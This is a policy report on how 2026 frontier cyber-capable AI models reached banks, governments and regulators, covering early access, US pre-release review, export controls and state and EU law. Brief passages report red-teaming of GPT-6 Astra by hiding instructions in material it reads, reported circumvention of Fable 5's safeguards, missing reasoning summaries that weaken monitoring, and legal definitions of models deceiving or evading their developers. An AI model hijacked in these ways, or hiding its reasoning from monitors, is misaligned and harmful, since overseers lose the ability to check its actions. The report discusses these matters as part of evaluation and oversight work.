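Despite the briefing, CISA still had no access to the model two weeks after the announcement, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Security teams at banks and power companies often rely on CISA for threat warnings and advice on what to fix first, so JPMorganChase could study the model before the agency that advises its sector. CISA had access by June, but Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use the model.

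Axios could not determine why CISA had to wait. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to relax its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and the White House had told agencies to phase out its products. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, used Mythos Preview anyway.

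The NSA's early access may worry banks abroad more than it reassures them. US agencies attack foreign networks as well as defend American ones, and Nextgov/FCW notes that they are known to stockpile exploits. An agency that uses the model to find a software flaw can report it to the software's maker, which protects every bank that uses the software, or keep it secret for later use. Sources told Axios that other organisations with access were mostly looking for flaws in their own networks, but an intelligence agency may use the model differently.

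JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named among its partners, many of which had used the model for weeks before the announcement. Retail Banker International, citing Reuters, reported that Bank of America had also taken part from the beginning and was testing the model internally. More banks therefore had early access than Anthropic's public list shows, and the unnamed organisations could include a smaller bank.

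### The Treasury meeting and the IMF

In the week of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Federal Reserve chair Jay Powell and the heads of several large Wall Street banks. They discussed the weaknesses that Mythos Preview had revealed, according to a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. The government was warning banks about a model whose first users Anthropic had already chosen. On 21 April, the Treasury was still negotiating its own access.

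Morgan Stanley and BNY said the following week that they were testing the model, and Goldman Sachs confirmed that it had access. The meeting may have helped them get access, but they may already have been talking to Anthropic. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed". Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, seemed less surprised and called it an "entirely predictable evolution of the technology" (S&P Global, 2026).

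Finance ministers, central bankers and regulators then met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Until just over a week earlier, most had expected to talk about war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos Preview dominated their discussions. This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic had not consulted financial authorities widely, since officials who had known about the model for weeks would probably have planned to discuss it.

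Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us" and said regulators would have to assess the threat quickly. He did not call for immediate rules, saying that governments could miss the target or distort the technology's development if they set rules too early, but that "things can get out of control" if they acted too late.

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic "a good example of a responsible company" but warned that the model could be "really bad" in the wrong hands. She was more critical of the lack of rules, saying "I don’t think there is a governance framework" for such cases.

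Other officials called for a coordinated international response, though some regulators doubted that governments would manage one because of the tensions between them. About ten days after the announcement, the head of the European Banking Authority, François-Louis Michaud, said his agency was "now contemplating what is the right answer". By then, some of the American banks had used the model for weeks.

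### Banks and supervisors that had to wait

Some European regulators and executives complained in Washington that they knew too little to judge the danger because most of them had not been able to test the model. Executives from a large European bank and a large European financial infrastructure group said they had not tried it. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," said the banker, whose bank had to rely on Anthropic's description of the danger.

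Anthropic planned to extend access to British and European banks after security checks. One person told Reuters that this could happen within days, and another that it could take weeks. S&P Global's source said eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, 31 days after the announcement. The Bank of England would not say whether any British bank had access.

Some of the banks without access got help indirectly. ING, the largest Dutch bank, worked with software vendors in Project Glasswing to put protections in place, and the Swiss bank UBS kept in touch with technology companies that were testing the model. This is a sensible way to protect shared software, but a vendor can only pass on what it knows about its own products, so it can't tell ING about flaws in programs ING wrote itself. A small bank may also have trouble getting a vendor's attention when its other customers are asking the same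 questions.

Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all institutions should have access to the model because this would keep competition fair and reduce the risk of misuse. His argument about competition is stronger than his argument about misuse. A bank that can repair its systems months before its rivals has an unearned advantage, but giving the model to thousands of institutions would create more places from which someone could misuse it.

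Supervisors in Asia and Australia were also reacting to a decision Anthropic had already made. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Mythos Leads Global Bank Regulators to Call For Increased Vigilance*, which relays a Reuters report of 20 April, describes their responses. The Monetary Authority of Singapore told financial firms to strengthen their defences and install patches promptly, and worked with the country's cybersecurity agency to protect other critical infrastructure. South Korea's financial supervisor met the security officials of financial companies. Two Australian regulators said they were monitoring the model. Supervisors can do all of this without the developer's help, but starting before the announcement would have been more useful.

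India's central bank discussed the model's risks with foreign regulators, Indian banks and government officials, and considered asking Anthropic for direct talks. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs much of the country's payment infrastructure, wanted early access for itself and a few banks so that they could look for flaws before the wider release. But Anthropic kept the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which would have made it hard for them to test it with Indian data. Even a developer willing to help might need weeks to arrange a useful test.

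The Financial Stability Board discussed frontier AI at a meeting on 1 June. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) summarises a statement in which the board warned that such models could sharply increase cyber risk and that rushed or badly executed patching could add to the problems. The next day, Anthropic announced that it was expanding Project Glasswing. It chose many vendors whose software other organisations depend on, so some banks that still lacked access would benefit when those vendors fixed their software.

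### Who saw GPT-6 Astra early

OpenAI began briefing governments on an earlier cyber model in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. When it decided in August to delay Astra, it "voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI made its warning public at the same time, 27 days before the launch, so banks and supervisors everywhere could learn that a dangerous model was coming. Before Mythos Preview launched, they had no official announcement to warn them.

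The US government then reviewed the model under a voluntary arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "productive process" the day before the launch, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that the government had requested no changes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). That could mean the reviewers were satisfied with the safeguards, or that they lacked the time or authority to ask for more.

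OpenAI's system card describes tests by several outside organizations. Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities, and SecureBio, a non-profit, tested its knowledge of biology and the safeguards against misuse of that knowledge. Gray Swan, a security company, tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in material it was reading. Four private firms, which OpenAI did not name, looked for ways around the model's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

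The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It found that up to 80% of the summaries of that reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks, and warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. OpenAI published this useful warning. But the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, so it could not warn about any problems the remaining tests might have found.

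It is less clear which infrastructure operators saw Astra early. Two days before the launch, OpenAI said that a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's advanced cyber abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. A bank or payment company may have been among them. Without names, outsiders cannot check whether the group covered the systems that other firms depend on most, or whether a financial supervisor was involved.

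OpenAI also staggered the launch. On 3 September, Astra went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a few days, a bank could start scanning its code but could hardly test and install the repairs. OpenAI announced the $1 billion in credits for defenders such as government agencies and utilities on the same day, SiliconANGLE reported, so a utility that needed the credits could not have used them to prepare for the launch.

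OpenAI did consider finance when it assessed Astra's risks. One of the three catastrophic cyber scenarios in the system card is a "major intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences". The others are an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure. For each, the company asked whether Astra would make the attack cheaper, faster or easier. This assessment goes further than OpenAI's safety framework, which does not mention banks, but it focuses more on the attacker's task than on how losses would spread between banks.

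OpenAI's work on biology is a clearer example of consultation. It brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity experts for two days to discuss how an attacker might use a future model and which tests would reveal the danger. The experts helped OpenAI define the main obstacles an attacker would face and suggested more safeguards. People who run payment and clearing systems could give similar advice on the financial scenario, because they know which failures would stop other firms from paying.

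### Why the developers told so few people

The developers' best reason for telling few people is to keep unpatched flaws secret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had yet to fix 99% of the flaws it had found, according to Cyber Daily. Anyone with access to the model could look for the same flaws, or could learn about them from a list without needing the model.

OpenAI had the same problem with Astra. It reported the flaws found in its expert-led tests to the software's maintainers but did not publicly name the browser and operating system. Irregular found that Astra could exploit a widely used cloud database to let a stranger read and change any data in it. A bank that keeps its accounts in that database would want to know immediately, but publishing the database's name could also help thieves.

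More recipients also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. The risk existed even with a small group. In April, Anthropic investigated reports that a few people had accessed Mythos Preview through an outside vendor, and told PYMNTS it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that vendor.

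These are good reasons to restrict the model and the list of flaws, but weaker reasons not to warn supervisors at all. The Bank of England could ask banks to keep extra staff ready for urgent repairs without knowing which programs had flaws. A private warning might still leak and cause alarm, and a supervisor who could not explain it to banks might struggle to get them to act. But news of Mythos Preview leaked before the launch, and OpenAI's public warning in August shows that a developer can announce a danger without revealing how to exploit it.

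### Did anyone outside change a launch?

The US government influenced how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it then limited the initial release to a few partners and told officials who they were, as Fortune (2026) reported. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so the company probably would not have chosen the restriction on its own.

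OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, but it had a strong reason to agree because the government had just forced Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models. A request from a bank or a foreign supervisor would not carry the same threat.

The evidence that outsiders influenced Mythos Preview is weaker and mostly concerns events after April. Anthropic wrote in June that its conversations with governments and the software industry had "informed how we’ve expanded the program". Outsiders may have pointed out that the first group had too few power, water and healthcare organisations, but Anthropic did not say who had asked for what, and it could have noticed the gap itself.

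In the April decision, Anthropic is known to have told US officials about the model and its plans for managing the risks, but there is no known evidence that any official asked the company to hold the model back or chose the partners. OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of its own tests and the Hugging Face incident. According to Brockman, the government's review then changed nothing.

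## What say does the US government have before a release?

The review process that President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary for developers and gives the US government no power to approve or block a model. But in the same month, the government used other powers, which led Anthropic to switch off two models. It also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which delayed its general release by 13 days. The government now reviews some models before launch under a framework it chose not to publish.

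### What the executive order set up

The government already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, access to each company's major new models before and after release. They didn't cover every frontier developer or make the test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

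Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that he had postponed an earlier version that asked for 90 days to review each model, and that the final one asks for up to 30. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp had wanted tighter restrictions, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had wanted companies to offer a first look voluntarily. The order largely follows the Bessent and Wiles approach.

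The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
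3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days are for the government. Banks and software vendors would make their repairs between the partners' access and general availability, but the order sets no minimum length for that period. In the earlier example, 400 banks share a flaw and 5% of the unpatched ones fix it each day. If a partner found the flaw and the vendor had a fix ready on the first day, about 279 banks would still be exposed at the public launch after a week's head start, compared with 86 after a 30-day head start.

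Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That restriction doesn't take away powers officials have under other laws, such as export controls.

### The Treasury and the limits of a cyber review

Trump ordered three departments to design the process: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA). The Treasury, which is responsible for financial stability, had no such role when Anthropic chose its first partners. But it isn't among the bodies that the NSA director must consult about which models are covered. The order doesn't mention the Federal Reserve or any other bank supervisor, though it lets the three departments work with other agencies "as appropriate".

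The order doesn't seem to cover effects on finance beyond cyber risk. It covers models based on their hacking ability, so it leaves out risks such as dependence on shared suppliers and lenders making similar decisions. The developers' own thresholds leave these out too. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than on AI safety more broadly. Axios also reported that the Commerce Department would not answer questions about why CAISI had no role in the order, although NIST's director is among the officials consulted on the process.

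The Treasury has a more direct role in repairing software. Trump told it to form a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would coordinate the search for flaws, verify them, and prioritize repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE. It uses frontier AI to find flaws faster and is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). The White House said GOLD EAGLE was already collecting reports from several industries and helping to distribute patches, according to PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative*.

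A clearinghouse could help with the flood of repairs described earlier. If 50 companies scan the same open-source program with the same model, the program's maintainers may receive 50 reports of one flaw. The clearinghouse could send them one report and tell banks which patches to install first. But the Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding so much sensitive information could attract attackers. It also found that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

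The clearinghouse has no say over when a model launches. Even if it knows that vendors haven't fixed hundreds of serious flaws that a new model can find, the order doesn't require anyone to consider that backlog when setting a release date.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, before officials had designed the voluntary process. The company had still shown the government the model in advance and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing reports that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards.

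The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American banks. On 26 June the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

HSF Kramer called this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. The government had previously used such controls mainly on chips and other computing hardware. The Commerce Department's export-control office can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product needs a licence. HSF Kramer thinks the office may use such letters for new models too, which would let it act quickly but make its actions hard for customers to predict.

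A bank that had built Fable 5 into its security work would have lost it for 19 days, with no time to test a replacement. The government may have had good reason to worry about the safeguards, and an attacker can do a lot of damage in a few days. But a sudden shutdown is also the kind of supplier failure that financial supervisors fear. It is unclear whether anyone asked those supervisors how the shutdown would affect banks.

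Another order of this kind might affect banks differently, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, American customers might keep their access while a bank in London or Toronto loses it. Even an American bank could have trouble if some of its security engineers were foreign nationals. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access.

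### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, until the government asked for the limited preview. Sam Altman announced the change as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

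Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the choice of partners. RANE, a risk intelligence company, said the federal government had vetted the partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told officials about their participation. The difference affects whether a bank that wants early access should approach OpenAI or Washington.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day. The 13-day delay gave the government more time to examine the model and the chosen partners a short head start. A bank outside the group gained little from the delay unless a partner fixed software the bank also used.

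### The framework completed in August

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, the White House went through the framework with those three and several other companies, including Meta and Nvidia.

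Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with those discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. One source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. The national security condition could be broader than the order's cyber test. It could cover a threat to the payment system, for example, but nobody outside the process can check whether it does.

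Officials reportedly want to see models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes their tests more realistic, because safeguards often change late in development. But it also leaves developers less time to fix a problem before the planned launch, and may make them more tempted to argue that the problem is minor. A group of officials from different parts of the administration runs the review. During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's employees have only limited use of it. If so, the review could also reduce the risk of accidents during internal use, which the order doesn't address.

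The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, although the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed ones. The exclusion is odd from a bank's point of view, because open releases are irreversible. It may matter less in practice, since many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model. But American developers of open models might be willing to. Some told Nolan they were unsure whether they could take part, and others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

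According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its September launch, so if there is a ban, it has exceptions. A foreign central bank still cannot know whether an American developer would be free to warn it about a model under review.

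### The September accord and the new task force

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord promising stronger internal controls, outside audits and reviews by a committee of each company's board. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions open.

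Trump then created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is supposed to consult critical infrastructure providers, among others. Bessent is also a member, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Banks therefore have a possible route to policymakers, which is different from a chance to comment on a particular launch.

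At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of the models themselves. Financial stability isn't a separate area, so the report may cover attacks on banks but miss runs, reliance on a few suppliers, and firms making similar trading decisions. According to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force is also building a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems to the government. Banks would benefit if the government passed these reports on to them.

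On 3 December, the White House published deadlines for the accord. By the end of December, each company must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release a model before an auditor had examined it.

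### Is this licensing in all but name?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government now sets the standards that models must meet, decides who gets them early and chooses when the public can have them, all without clear authority from Congress. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He also thinks that Anthropic's experience makes a "voluntary" request hard to refuse.

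People with different politics agree with this description. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also called it "de facto licensing". They don't all want the same remedy. Thierer objects that the system is arbitrary and burdensome. Conner would accept a temporary power to restrict dangerous models if Congress created it and courts could review its use. He worries that a president could use a secret process to favour one company or punish another.

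The administration argues that cooperation works better than compulsion. Bessent defended the order's voluntary approach the day after Trump signed it, according to FedScoop, and in the order the administration promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". A voluntary process can start within weeks, while a licensing law could take years and might be out of date by the time it took effect. When reporters asked about the unpublished framework, a White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

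The government has good reasons to keep part of the process secret. If it published its cyber test, developers could train models to score below the threshold without making them much safer, and attackers could learn which abilities officials consider most useful. These reasons justify withholding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but not how long a review lasts, how a developer can challenge the result, or what makes an organisation a trusted partner.

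"Licensing in all but name" describes June better than September. In June, one company lost access to its own market and another waited for approval. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a review in which, according to Greg Brockman, the government asked for no changes. The clearest test of whether a review amounts to a license would be for a developer to decline one and launch anyway, but no developer is publicly known to have done so with a covered model. Developers may be afraid to refuse, or they may find the review useful or little burden.

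In some ways, developers have less protection than a licence would give them. A bank that applies for a licence can read the standards it must meet and challenge a refusal. Anthropic cooperated before launching Fable 5 and lost access three days later, and the executive order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. The government's say is hard to measure because it depends less on the written process than on what officials might do if a company ignored them.

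### What a community bank can find out

Trump's order directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Rob Nichols, who heads the American Bankers Association, called the order a constructive step, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). American Banker's headline, *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, slightly overstates the order, because CISA must only "facilitate" access, no bank has a right to it, and the help depends on available funding.

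A community bank that tried to plan around the review process would find large gaps:

| The bank's question | What it can find out | What it can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model dangerous enough to be covered? | The order's test concerns cyber ability | The threshold |
| Is a dangerous model about to launch? | A review can last up to 30 days | Whether one is under way, unless someone announces it |
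| Can we get the model early? | The developer and the government choose partners together | The criteria and the full list of partners |
| What did the review find? | Sometimes a developer's own account | The government's assessment |
| Could we lose a model we rely on? | It happened in June 2026 | What would make it happen again |

A large bank can fill some of these gaps by asking its contacts at the Treasury or the developer. A community bank usually depends on a software vendor that may know no more than it does. It might want to postpone a system upgrade if a covered model is two weeks from launch, but under the current process it may hear about the model only when its customers do.

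## What do laws and financial supervisors require of developers?

AI laws in the EU and California require the largest developers to assess severe risks and document them around the time they release a model. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Of the authorities enforcing these laws, only the European Commission has a clear power to restrict or withdraw a model. Financial supervisors can inspect some of the companies that supply technology to banks, but their powers concern the service a bank buys, so they can't stop a developer from releasing a model to everyone else.

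### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, a month before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model. The Act's preamble gives disruption of critical sectors and harm to economic security as examples of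 systemic risk.

This is closer to a bank supervisor's idea of systemic risk than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's main policies, because it includes the spread of harm. But a developer could argue that it doesn't have to study bank runs, because they spread through frightened depositors rather than through a value chain.

Before and after release, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. Mehta (2026) writes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that formal rules on testing models are generally lacking, with these duties the main exception, and that systems a company builds only for its own use are still largely outside any formal regulation.

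Most of the detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, but Meta refused. For every model with systemic risk, signatories must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include many banks relying on one model.

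A signatory must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, by a standard it sets itself, and must not release the model if they aren't. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before the model reaches the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The office doesn't have to approve the report, so the developer can release the model before officials have finished reading it. If the Commission later finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

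These duties apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market. A limited release to American partners might not count, even though an attacker who stole the model could use it against a European bank.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. OpenAI uses similar figures in its Frontier Governance Framework. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

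- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item does not include cyber weapons, so if a model only helps a human hacker, the damage may fall outside the definition, however large it is.

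A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The state doesn't review the report first. Breaking a promise in the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

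California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, death or injury from the theft of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a bank could file its own report.

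California's law lets AI companies design their own safety practices and lets the state check their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The report recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. For banks, the law's narrow definition of an incident may be the bigger obstacle.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they later dropped the ban and moved the law much closer to California's.

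New York put the office that oversees the law inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, so the same department could hear about a dangerous model from its developer and about unusual outages from banks. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York send confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help supervisors elsewhere but wouldn't give them a say in whether a model is released.

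Illinois's SB 315 follows California's approach and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can show that a company ignored its own rules, but it may come months after the model in question went on sale.

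### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of this state law with national rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. A model that gave a human hacker help with such a weapon would then count if the help was "not publicly available". The bill doesn't define a cyber weapon. Property damage under the bill excludes falls in the value of equity, so a collapse in bank shares after an attack would not count towards the $1 billion.

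The bill's requirements grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Size over three years | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
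| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside organisation assess its safety measures at least every six months |

The licensed organisation would judge whether a company's framework was good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An ordinary auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework. The licensed organisation could hire specialists for part of the work, such as people who run payment systems, but it wouldn't have to.

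For a limited release such as Claude Mythos Preview's, the developer could postpone its public report and send it only to the Commerce Department if partners received the model under confidentiality terms for security reasons. This would keep some dangerous details from attackers but also leave banks outside the partner group uninformed.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and challenge a final order in court. Federal officials couldn't use other laws to restrict a model because it posed such a risk. That might have prevented the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models, or at least forced officials to justify it in more detail.

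The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. Because it refers to "new" obligations, it may not override laws that states have already passed. An earlier draft of the policy, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That override would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the July bill has no time limit.

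Congress has made little visible progress on the FRONTIER Act. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee to work on it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

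On 19 November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, released a summary of an updated version of the bill and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The July details may therefore change. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A three-day payment failure

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to break into a payment processor, a company that moves money between shops and banks, and the processor stops working for three days. Nobody dies, but firms lose a total of $2 billion. Shops lose sales, suppliers borrow at short notice because their customers' payments haven't arrived, and the processor has to rebuild its systems.

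In the EU, the developer would have had to assess this risk before release. The code requires signatories to consider large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the Act requires all developers of such models to assess systemic risks. California law would require the developer to consider what the model could do without human oversight. GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network by itself, so a developer with a model like that could hardly ignore the risk. If a model could only advise a hacker, the developer would have less reason under California law to assess the risk. The FRONTIER Act would largely close that gap. None of these laws clearly requires the developer to forecast the $2 billion.

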